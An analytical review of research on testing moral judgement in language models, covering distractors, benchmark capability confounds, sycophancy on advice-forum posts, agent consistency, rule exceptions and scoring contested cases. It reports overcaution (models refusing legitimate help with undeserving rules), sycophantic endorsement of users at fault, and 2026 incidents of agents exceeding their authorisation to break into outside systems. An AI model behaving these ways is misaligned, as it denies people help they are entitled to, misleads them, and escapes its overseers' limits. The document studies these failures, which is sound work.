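Some facts should not change a moral verdict. Whether the passer-by enjoyed a picnic that morning has no bearing on whether he should return the wallet. People don't always meet this standard. In some psychological experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics question how reliable these experiments are.

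Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They collected 30 short narratives and 30 pictures, each set split evenly between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief could reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They placed the narratives before items from three sources: short scenarios with a choice of two actions, everyday judgements from the collection behind Delphi, and posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. A prompt might describe a foul smell, continue with "Later", and then describe the victim of a hit-and-run whom the model can help or ignore.

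For the two-action scenarios, they measured how much probability the model gave to the action that follows a moral rule:

probability of following the rule / (probability of following it + probability of breaking it)

In clear cases like the hit-and-run, unpleasant narratives lowered this figure for Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on average. Most of that fall came from adding extra text of any kind. Every kind of narrative lowered this model's figure, including the pleasant ones. Compared with neutral narratives, unpleasant ones lowered the figure by little more than 10 points in any model.

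The other small models also became more disapproving after an unpleasant narrative. Qwen3-4B gave the answer "It's wrong" over 20 points more probability than with no narrative, and over 15 points more than with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on either the everyday judgements or the forum posts. The other three have three or four billion parameters. The study is good evidence that small models are easily swayed, which matters to builders who plan to use one as a cheap judge, but it gives much less reason to worry about large models.

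### A good score or just a capable model

Scores on a moral benchmark may rise only because models become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines how far safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. It covers ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-based adventure games. In its analysis, scores for how well a model's answers fit human preferences correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

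The history of ETHICS fits this explanation. GPT-4 beat models trained specifically on the dataset, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it did so through general ability. No one seems to have repeated the ETHICS comparison with current models.

A score that rises with general ability can still be useful. Someone who reads well and knows a lot about people will usually be better at predicting what others find rude, and a system needs that knowledge to behave decently. But a high score doesn't show how the system will use that knowledge.

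A model's score after training on a dataset can rise because the model has greater general ability, not because the dataset taught it more. For example, last year's model might score 84% after training on the dataset and this year's 91%. If this year's model already scored 90% before that training, the dataset added only one point. Dataset builders should always report each model's score before and after training on the dataset.

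### Acceptable answers and moral competence

These weaknesses all arise because a model can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason. Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, start from this problem in their *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. They argue that competence would be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well in untested situations.

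Their main difficulty is what they call the facsimile problem. A model has read so much moral discussion that it can reproduce the usual answer to a familiar question and the usual reasons for it, which may look exactly like reasoning. Psychologists' dilemmas are particularly unsuitable as tests because they were designed to reveal human biases and are discussed all over the internet. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's contributors teaches, the roadmap calls for new questions that a model can't have seen and that work against its ability to guess what the questioner wants. One such question involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

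The roadmap next proposes varying each question systematically. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent system should change its verdict when that detail is added, but not when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday. Testers should also vary the format, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question. This amounts to running the tests of Fitzgerald and of Shaw and colleagues on the same items.

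Haas and colleagues also discuss pluralism. In the *UAB Reporter* account, the difficulty is that norms vary between cultures and fields of life, so a single test can't cover them all, and developing local ones may take a shared global effort. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, emphasise instead that a model can answer from many incompatible points of view, depending on the prompt, so it is unclear whether it has a stable moral outlook to measure. They consider this the most serious of the roadmap's problems.

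Some researchers have already tried to test more than verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most scenarios come with their moral features already picked out. The wallet record has this problem because it mentions little except the wallet, the woman and the fact that she hasn't noticed. A harder version would mention the wallet once in a page about a shopping trip. Their method scores five abilities separately: picking out the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent verdict, and recognising when more information is needed. To test the last ability, a tester could leave out who owned the wallet and give credit only to a model that asks. *Beyond Verdicts*, a later paper by team members Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, repeats the complaint that evaluations focus on whether models match human judgements.

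### Moral reasoning at the highest stages

If models imitate moral reasoning, we might expect them to imitate the most impressive kind. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical adults |
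|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Larger models tended to score slightly higher, and the effect was statistically significant, but every model's average fell between 5.0 and 6.0. Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher had no significant effect. The averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61.

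Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training rewards answers that mention rights, dignity and universal principles, so models learn to talk this way whatever the question. This is plausible, but the study gives it only modest support, since the type of training a model had received made no significant difference. Models of different sizes also do not correspond to children of different ages, so it is hard to say what "development" they should have shown. A person who applied the same principles to every dilemma would produce an equally flat pattern without imitating anybody.

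Some models also argued at Stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models with special training in reasoning. Across all models, stated reasons and choices were fairly closely related.

A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be a fault, but Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to find it because someone can defend either choice at any stage. An answer that Heinz should not steal the drug, for example, may be based on the law or on the chemist's rights. A more direct test, which needs no theory of stages, would check whether the reasons a model gives support its choice. A response that gives the owner's loss as the main consideration but recommends keeping the wallet would fail.

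### Telling users what they want to hear

Test items usually involve strangers, whereas people using a chatbot ordinarily describe their own quarrels and hope for its support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

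The figure probably reflects ordinary mistakes as well as flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the forum's, but not with the same models' verdicts when a neutral party asks. GPT-4 misjudged many long posts even in a plain test. The forum had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong, so the set couldn't show whether a model is too harsh. And since the forum sides with most posters overall, a model that had only learned the usual outcome would side with too many of the posters in this set.

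Two further collections suggest that flattery plays a large part. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39% of responses, and the models did so far more often. On more than 6,500 statements describing potentially harmful acts, including deception and irresponsibility, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a side. A tester could separate flattery from error by submitting each post twice, once in the author's words and once as the other person's complaint. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites work by van Nuenen and Sachdeva in which verdicts flipped when only the point of view changed.

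Flattery also worsens how people say they intend to behave. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about a conflict and either a flattering or a critical reply, and another 800 discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattery were more convinced that they were right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. Yet they rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

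These ratings strengthen the case against relying on users' approval to teach decency, as Worley proposed. A dataset can counter this with examples in which the user is at fault and a good reply tells them so kindly, as many replies in ProsocialDialog do. The test should include such users too, because a model can label a stranger's behaviour correctly and still excuse the same behaviour in the user.

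### Comparing verdicts with actions

An agent's conduct is harder to test than its judgement, because the tester has to build a situation and let the agent act in it. Libert and colleagues built three such situations for nine leading models. In one, a monitoring system detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent can sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused it because of its price. In the third, a customer asks a direct question about data privacy, and the agent has instructions to send a link.

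Either choice is defensible in each situation, so they did not mark any choice as wrong. They tested whether the agent followed a consistent policy, using four conditions:

- The decision stays the same when only the wording changes.
- As the stakes rise, from a small leak to a poisoned school, the decision may switch once but must not go back and forth.
- In identical runs, the agent mostly does the same thing.
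- When everyone concerned prefers one option and the rules permit it, the agent takes that option.

Libert and colleagues wrote five differently worded versions of each situation at five levels of seriousness and ran every combination 100 times. Chance alone would produce some variation between the versions. If an agent intervenes in 60% of runs overall, its rate for one version would typically differ from that by about 5 points. The researchers subtracted this expected variation and counted only the rest as instability. They then combined the four conditions with a geometric mean, so an agent that fails one of them completely scores zero.

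No model passed in all three situations, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that the idea of alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That conclusion goes too far, because the situations are deliberately so finely balanced that small changes can tip the decision. The agents might be much steadier when the choice is clearer, such as whether to return a dropped wallet. The 99-point change is also a maximum, not a typical result. Even so, testing an agent with a single wording can't show how it will behave.

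The experiment doesn't show whether the agents acted against their own moral judgements, because nobody asked the agents for them. Shaw and colleagues mention two 2025 studies that report a "value-action gap" between the values models state and the values their actions imply. The obvious way to test for this gap in everyday decency would be to give a model the same case as a question and as a task. For example, a shopping assistant might discover that a shop has refunded its user twice. The tester would ask one copy of the model whether it is acceptable to keep quiet about such a refund, let a second copy discover one while doing its job, and give a third copy the same job with a reminder to be honest with shops.

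| Verdict when asked | Action on the job | Action after the reminder | What probably needs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Tells the shop | Tells the shop | Nothing in this case |
| Acceptable | Keeps quiet | Tells the shop | The model's judgement |
| Unacceptable | Keeps quiet | Tells the shop | Recognising that a norm applies |
| Unacceptable | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Acting on the norm |

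The planning models in NormAct improved when told the rule, which suggests that some of them belong in the third row. A test of judgement alone would give full marks to models in the first, third and fourth rows. The tester should repeat each run and reword the task several times to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern, and should report how often the model does something it has itself called unacceptable.

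### Questions to ask about a reported score

1. Did the model judge an action, give advice to someone involved, or act? A score for one says little about the others.
2. Which part of the benchmark did the testers use, and what would a program score by always giving the commonest label?
3. What exactly did they ask, and how much did the score change when they asked it differently?
4. How many items were there, and is the lead over the next model larger than the margin of error?
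5. Could the items have been in the training data? If so, how did the model do on new or altered ones?
6. Does the verdict change when a decisive fact changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does?
7. What did the same model score before it trained on the dataset?
8. Whose labels count as correct, and have the testers looked at the items that the model got wrong?
9. Which version of the model did they test, and with what settings? Dennis and colleagues recommend publishing both and repeating the test over time, because developers keep updating chatbots and their safety filters, and last year's score may describe a system that nobody can use any more.

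## Judging the objection that everyday standards leave hard cases out

A system might return every dropped wallet and admit every breakage but still do badly in difficult situations. Researchers who build everyday datasets often exclude such situations, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ETHICS, so a high score on these datasets cannot show how a model would handle hard cases.

A hard case is a situation in which norms conflict, a rule has an exception, or thoughtful people disagree. Critics can object that everyday standards leave out any of these three kinds. They can also object that AI systems have powers no child has, and so meet situations that no upbringing covers. These four objections need separate answers, because a good reply to one may not answer another.

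### Conflicting norms

Suppose an old man collapses beside the passer-by just as the woman drops her wallet, and the passer-by can't both run after her and help him. An everyday dataset would label both actions acceptable, but it wouldn't rank them. Its builders also couldn't write a record for every such conflict, because 1,000 norms form 499,500 pairs that might conflict. Even within one pair, the right choice can depend on details such as whether a nurse is already helping the man.

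One defence is that the builders never promised to settle such conflicts. The disclaimer that probably came from EthicsNet, for instance, excluded difficult philosophical questions. That clears the builder of overclaiming, but the finished system will still face these conflicts, for example when an old man collapses in front of it.

Dennis and colleagues offer a better defence, based on what to work on first. They describe a dilemma from the machine ethics literature in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. Researchers can argue for years about whether he may break in, but anyone deploying a machine has plainer worries to settle first, such as whether a car will drive safely even when driving unsafely would save time, or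 whether a healthcare system will put patients ahead of its designers' sponsorship deals. Dennis and colleagues argue that machine ethics has neglected this basic competence because the field's closeness to moral philosophy drew researchers towards dilemmas.

A fatal accident supports the case for everyday standards. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) recounts how a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A better answer to the trolley problem would not have helped her, because everyone would agree that the car should have stopped.

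Dennis and colleagues weaken their own case when they write that most of the moral problems people face, most of the time, have no accepted answer. If that were true, basic competence would cover only a minority of moral life. Their reason is that these are the problems people remember, but how well people remember a problem is poor evidence of how common it is. People remember an agonising decision about a parent's care and forget holding doors open for others. Nobody seems to have counted, but easy cases are probably much more common than memory suggests.

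The argument for teaching basic competence first is therefore sound about the order of work, but it does not show that a builder can release a system that has only basic competence.

### Why philosophers' dilemmas make poor tests

LaCroix argues that filling this gap by adding trolley problems to benchmarks, as a critic might want, misunderstands what the problems are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a discussion of abortion. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what explains the difference. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them.

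LaCroix states the conclusion of a trolley thought experiment as a conditional: if someone's intuitions follow a particular pattern, then a certain principle explains why. The thought experiment does not establish that diverting the trolley is right. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution, so a tester who marks one answer as correct makes what LaCroix calls a category mistake.

LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected nearly 40 million data points. One of the researchers said its purpose was purely descriptive, but a month after publishing the results, three of them proposed a system that would make such decisions by aggregating people's votes. A car that scored well against these data would agree with the players on average, but LaCroix worries that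 manufacturers could present the score as proof that the car is ethical.

This argument is convincing against answer keys for dilemmas, but part of it also applies to everyday datasets. LaCroix makes the same complaint about Scruples, the collection of forum disputes, because a score on it measures agreement with the people who judged the disputes. The complaint matters less for a case like a dropped wallet, where hardly anyone doubts the popular verdict.

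The other limit is that many hard cases are not philosophers' dilemmas. Nearly everyone would stay with the old man and let the wallet go, so a tester can fairly mark that answer as correct even though two norms conflict. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in AI research, and his argument gives builders no reason to skip testing conflicts that people resolve easily.

### Rules with exceptions

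The rule against hitting has an exception for self-defence, and the rule about returning wallets has exceptions too. Suppose the passer-by has just watched the woman take the wallet from a man's pocket. Handing it back to her would follow the rule children learn, "give it to the person who dropped it", but defeat its purpose, which is to return belongings to their owners. A model trained on a thousand examples of returned wallets may, with high confidence, give this one to the thief.

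In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested models on exceptions of this kind. Their test set, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short scenarios about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" into the pool at a summer camp. The last rule was new, and the scenarios gave its purpose, such as protecting children's art from splashes. For each rule, they varied whether the action defeated the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose. They asked people in the United States whether breaking the rule was all right.

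People distinguished sharply between the scenarios. About 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, while only 5% would let a traveller with three hours until a flight go to the front. About 70% would let a child cannonball to escape a bee. In 58 of the 148 scenarios, the accepted answer was that the person could break the rule.

The researchers tested Delphi alongside general-purpose language models such as InstructGPT. The table converts the published accuracies and error rates into approximate numbers of scenarios.

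| Model | Justified exceptions missed (of 58) | Unjustified breaches allowed (of 90) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "no" | 58 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Delphi | 56 | 1 | 61.3% |
| InstructGPT | 52 | 1 | 64.4% |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 34 | 17 | 66.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0 | 90 | 39.2% |

Delphi scored high on ordinary examples, but on these cases it did almost exactly as well as a program that ignores the scenario. About 98% of its errors came from sticking to the rule. Anyone who took its score on ordinary examples as a general measure of moral judgement would have been misled. ALBERT-xxlarge, an older model, made the opposite mistake and allowed everything.

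The guiding questions came from research on how people judge exceptions. Before giving a verdict, the model had to consider the purpose of the rule, whether the action would defeat it, and what else was at stake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the results as evidence that prompts based on human reasoning bring models closer to human judgement. But the table shows that while the questions helped InstructGPT find about 18 more justified exceptions, they also led it to accept about 16 more breaches that people would not allow. The model also did little better than random on the central question of whether an action fitted the purpose of the rule. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 37% for random answers.

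These models are old, and three rules are a small sample of morality. The design is still useful because it holds each rule fixed and varies the facts. A builder could do the same for a rule about found wallets by writing 50 scenarios in which the owner is a thief, the wallet is a prop in a street play, or the finder is a police officer collecting evidence.

Such variations can also go into the training data. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) describes a dataset of more than 1.2 million entries covering 116,000 actions. The entries give contexts that make an action more or less acceptable and explain why. Keeping a wallet becomes more acceptable if the owner has just given it away, and less so if she needs the money for medicine. This weakens the objection considerably, since everyday data doesn't have to consist of bare rules. But no list of exceptions is complete, and a model could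 memorise a million of them without learning the rule's purpose.

A model can also become too willing to make exceptions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that most models moved towards breaking the rule when researchers added facts about consequences, emotions or relationships to scenarios about rules much like Bernard Gert's. The average shift was close to zero for cheating but reached 0.157 for depriving someone of pleasure. Some of these shifts may have been right, since a good reason should change a verdict. But a user's sad story can be a bad reason as easily as a good one, so a test needs some added facts that justify breaking the rule and some that only seem to.

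### When a model sees the exception and refuses anyway

A model may recognise an exception to a rule and still not act on it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 configurations of recent models from seven families on 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. Some of the rules were just, and the models ought to have refused. The others did not deserve compliance, because whoever imposed the rule had no authority to, because the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, or because the user had a compelling reason to break a sound rule.

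Models helped with 24.6% of the requests about undeserving rules and 4.2% of those about just ones, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the difference. Of the four undeserving types, they helped least with requests based on a justified exception, at 22.7%. Grok-4 helped most often, with 58.0% of the requests about undeserving rules, but it also helped users evade 33.5% of the just ones, so it was more permissive than the others rather than better at telling the rules apart.

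In 57.5% of the cases with undeserving rules, the responses discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the problem and decline anyway. The true share is probably lower than 57.5%, because a language model classified the responses and human reviewers found that it reported such discussion too often.

The study also sets a demanding standard for helpfulness. The requests had to be for help evading a rule rather than challenging it, and the study counted referring the user to a lawyer or an appeals process as a failure to help. A cautious adult who had heard only one side of a dispute with a landlord might well suggest an appeal first. But this only partly defends the models, which declined 59.6% of the time even when a helpful answer needed no dangerous knowledge.

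Pattison and colleagues trace this behaviour to safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They did not test whether examples of returned wallets have a similar effect. But their results show that current models, like Delphi, can apply a rule well beyond the clear cases it suits. A builder who adds thousands of examples of rule-following should therefore test for the same side effect.

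### Disagreement about what is owed

Now suppose the woman has gone before the passer-by can stop her, and the wallet contains an address two hours away. Hardly anyone would say he may keep the money, but people will disagree about whether he must post the wallet, take it to a police station or spend his Saturday delivering it. A better-written rule would not remove the disagreement, because people differ over how much trouble a person should take for a stranger.

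Dataset builders can partly answer this objection by keeping annotators' votes, so that the data show where people differ. It still applies to anyone who assumes that a model that agrees with people on clear cases will also agree with them on contested ones. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared agreement on clear and contested cases by asking language models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, using choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Kidney allocation is far from everyday manners, but these choices include both kinds of case.

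When one patient had the advantage on every count, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the advantages conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. For example, people would let a patient's dependent children outweigh a record of serious crimes, but these models often would not. Agreement on the clear choices therefore gave little indication of how the models would weigh conflicting considerations.

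Departing from a narrow majority is not necessarily a mistake. The lack of variation in the models' answers is more troubling. Across 14 choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. One person who answered the same questions repeatedly might be just as consistent. But as Dickerson and colleagues point out, a single deployed model may answer everybody, so its choices would replace the range of choices people make.

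### Powers that children do not have

An AI system that finds something sensitive can have options that a child who finds a wallet does not. The child can return the wallet, keep it or leave it. Suppose an AI office assistant finds a file of passwords that an employee has left in a shared folder. The assistant could tell the employee, but it could also log in to her accounts to "secure" them, search every other folder for similar files, or report her to the whole company. A record about a wallet found on a pavement does not indicate whether permission to open the folder includes permission to use the passwords.

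A judge that is right 99.9% of the time would look excellent on any benchmark in this field. But if it guided a million decisions a day, about 1,000 of them would be wrong, and many could be wrong in the same way.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorisation and broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents show that the concern is real, but they do not show what difference everyday moral training would have made.

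Defenders of everyday standards can reply that the relevant norms are often familiar. A well-raised child knows not to use what belongs to someone else, not to go in without permission, and to tell the owner what has happened. The difficulty is recognising that a password file resembles a wallet and a server resembles a house. Dataset builders can write records that make these connections, but they should recheck each verdict, because the right act for a person may be wrong for a machine. For example, a colleague who locks an exposed account may deserve thanks, but an assistant that does so without authority sets a worrying precedent.

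Worley proposes that a system learn from correction while it does a real job, which would at least expose it to the right kind of situation. The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that good examples can carry over from conversation to action, but their examples were about difficult situations and included careful ethical reasons. Nobody has shown that plain examples of good manners have the same effect on a system with access to accounts and servers, so the case for everyday standards is weakest here.

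### Recognising a hard case and handing it over

A system does not have to resolve a hard case if it can notice one and ask somebody. This reply is attractive because it applies to all four objections. It also fits the child standard, since a well-raised child who doesn't know what to do fetches an adult.

*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that learns to ask clarifying questions about moral situations. It starts from a situation given without context, such as lying to a friend, which has a default verdict of bad, OK or good. It then looks for the question whose possible answers would most strengthen or weaken that verdict. For "keeps a wallet he found", it would be useful to ask whether the owner had given it to him, because a "yes" would reverse the verdict and a "no" would confirm it. Asking about the wallet's colour would not help, because the answer would not affect the verdict.

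A system also needs to decide when a question is worth the delay. In the simplest version, it should ask when

p × C > a

where p is the probability that its preferred action is wrong, C is the cost of acting wrongly, and a is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong action costs 20 and a question costs 1. If the system estimates p at 0.02, the left side is 0.4 and it acts without asking. If the true figure in this unfamiliar situation is 0.3, the left side should have been 6 and the system should have asked.

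The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and training only on easy cases makes that estimate less accurate. If every training example has a unanimous label, the model learns to be confident about all of them and doesn't learn to lower its confidence when a situation is unusual. It may therefore treat a hard case as an easy one, as Delphi seems to have done with the queue.

Several studies suggest that language models are poor at withholding judgment. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash social situations that could not be interpreted with confidence from the evidence. Only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty. The rest settled on one story, gave advice as if the facts were known, or otherwise closed the question. The study is small, but Dickerson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models the option of flipping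 a coin to choose between patients. People used this option across most of the choices, while the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with the option to say "I need more information" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. The models began to choose the coin too, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had made a decision. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. So training on contested cases can lead a model to express doubt, but often in different cases from the ones people find hard.

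That test was rather harsh, because one person may flip a coin where another finds the choice easy, and the model had no information about whose decision it was predicting. Two simple programs built only from these data correctly predicted 64% and 67% of the decisions, about the same as the best language model's 66%. The patients' profiles may not contain enough information to predict who will hesitate. A fairer target would be the share of people who hesitate over each choice.

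A system also has to notice which fact makes a case hard. Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with members of the public on 12 published scenarios and 12 new ones that buried the important facts among irrelevant details. On the published scenarios, judges rated every model at least as good as people at picking out what mattered. On the new ones, they rated three of the six significantly worse. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have beaten the human answer in only about 41% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at picking out what mattered but better at identifying what further information it needed.

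The comparison has weaknesses. Kilov and colleagues used only the best human answer for each scenario, and the new scenarios were unpublished as well as cluttered, so the reversal may be partly due to models' familiarity with the published ones. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a model will notice when a real situation is hard, since real situations are both new and cluttered.

A builder can train a system to recognise the boundary between clear and hard cases by including records in which the right action is to ask. These work best in pairs. In one record, a passer-by sees a wallet fall from a woman's pocket, and he should give it to her. In the other, he finds it on the ground between two women, and he should ask whose it is. The "insufficient evidence" answers that Zhou and colleagues used work in a similar way. But a builder can label only the hard cases that somebody has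 thought of, and a pavement scene can contain others. The designers of the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, had not prepared it for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

Handing decisions to a person can cause problems too. While the passer-by looks for somebody to ask, the old man is still lying on the ground. A system therefore needs a person who is available to answer and a safe action to take while it waits, such as calling an ambulance. Asking too often can also make supervision worse, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them. A tester should score both mistakes, deciding hard cases alone and passing on easy ones.

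### Sufficient, necessary or useful

Together, the objections show that everyday competence is not enough. Delphi failed almost completely on exceptions, so a model can do well on ordinary judgements and badly on slightly altered ones. Newer models may do better, but their developers need to test them on such cases before claiming so. Developers should not describe a system as "ethical" or "safe to act alone" because it scored well on an everyday benchmark.

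The claim that everyday competence is necessary still holds. The passer-by can't choose well between the old man and the wallet unless he knows that both matter. He also has to understand why people return wallets to see that the woman has no right to the one she stole. A system that fails the plain version of either case has little to reason with in the harder one. The exception would be a machine whose job is so narrow that it never encounters the everyday norm.

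Even so, some builders may not need a *training set* of everyday cases. Leading language models already do well on short everyday scenarios, so another 10,000 examples of someone returning a lost wallet may teach them very little. Such examples are more likely to help when they supply something the model lacks, such as the reason for a norm, a plausible exception, or practice in acting on norms it can already identify.

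An everyday dataset is most useful as a test for ruling systems out. An assistant that would keep the wallet doesn't need to be tested on harder cases like Hal and Carla's, while returning the wallet shows only that an assistant is worth testing further.

Moving from a child's standard to an adult's would not avoid the problem, because hard cases occur at every level. The case of the boy who broke his father's camera and admitted it is well within a child's experience, yet a single label could not describe what he did. A builder should therefore mark the hard cases within the everyday data and report separate scores for plain cases, exceptions, conflicts and cases with missing facts. If a test has 900 plain cases and 100 hard ones, a system that gets all the plain ones right and all the hard ones wrong will still score 90% overall.

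## Scoring hard cases that have no agreed answer

A builder who marks the hard cases in a dataset still needs a way to score them. Suppose the dropped wallet holds an identity card and a ticket for a flight on Sunday. The owner lives two hours away, and the passer-by has promised to help his sister move house on Saturday. He can deliver the wallet or keep his promise, but not both, and thoughtful people will choose differently. Labelling one action "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable" would only reflect the builder's preference, but the record for each case can include other information to score answers against.

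| What the record stores | What the score reports |
|---|---|
| The values on each side, here kindness to a stranger and loyalty to a sister | Which values a model tends to put first |
| The votes of, say, 100 people | How far the model's spread of answers is from theirs |
| Points that a good answer should cover, such as whether the sister could find other help | How many of these points the model covers |
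| Several versions of the case, reworded or compared with other cases | Whether the model's choices are consistent |

### Recording which value wins

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, scored models on the values behind their choices. Their dataset has 1,360 everyday conflicts, all written by GPT-4 in the following way:

1. The team gave GPT-4 an action from Social Chemistry 101, such as eating food one dislikes. GPT-4 turned it into a dilemma with a background (a friend serves you a dish you dislike), a complication (the friend took great trouble over it) and a question (do you eat it or not?).
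2. GPT-4 wrote a short story about what could go wrong after each action.
3. It then listed the people affected and the values behind each action. Eating the dish expresses care for the friend, and refusing it expresses honesty.
4. The team generated over 50,000 dilemmas and dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics.

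When a model chooses an action, the values attached to that action count as selected, and those attached to the other action count as neglected. A value's score is its selected count minus its neglected count, divided by the total of the two. If honesty is at stake 200 times and the model takes the honest side 110 times, honesty scores (110 − 90) / 200, or +10%. Chiu and colleagues also grouped the values under five theories, including Aristotle's virtues and Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

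They tested six models of the time. All six favoured self-expression over survival, which covers economic and physical security. The models differed on truthfulness: GPT-4-turbo favoured it by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B neglected it by 9.7%. If these percentages work as in the example, GPT-4-turbo chose the truthful option about 55 times in 100 and Mixtral about 45 times.

Chiu and colleagues also compared two models with their developers' published principles. GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency over privacy, although OpenAI's principles include protecting people's privacy. Claude 3 Haiku put safety and caution above freedom and innovation, in line with one of Anthropic's principles. The team then tried to change GPT-4-turbo's priorities through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Clear instructions about values had little effect, though newer models may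 respond better.

The scores depend on GPT-4 having attached the right values to each action. A guest might eat the dish because he is hungry or wants to avoid a scene, and the score would still count this as care. GPT-4 also produced some themes more often than others, and truthfulness made up more than half of the values the team could match to Aristotle's virtues. To check whether the dilemmas were realistic, the team took 30 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum and found the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged only about half of these 90 matches to be really similar. A builder could improve this method by having people label the values.

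### Comparing a model's answers with people's

Suppose 60 of 100 people would deliver the wallet and 40 would help the sister. A model that answers the same question 100 times chooses delivery 95 times. Majority scoring counts the model as right, because it agrees with most people. The distance between the two distributions is

|0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35

on a scale from 0, where the splits are identical, to 1, where everyone gives one answer and the model always gives the other. Here the model treats a question that divides people as almost settled, which majority scoring would miss.

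*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with 51,776 individual judgements. Because models were trained on a great deal of the forum's text, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini never recognised afterwards as coming from the forum. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

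The average distance was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from several models reduced it to 0.22. The models' answers were close to people's when people agreed with one another. When people split almost evenly, the distance rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. In those cases, they often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

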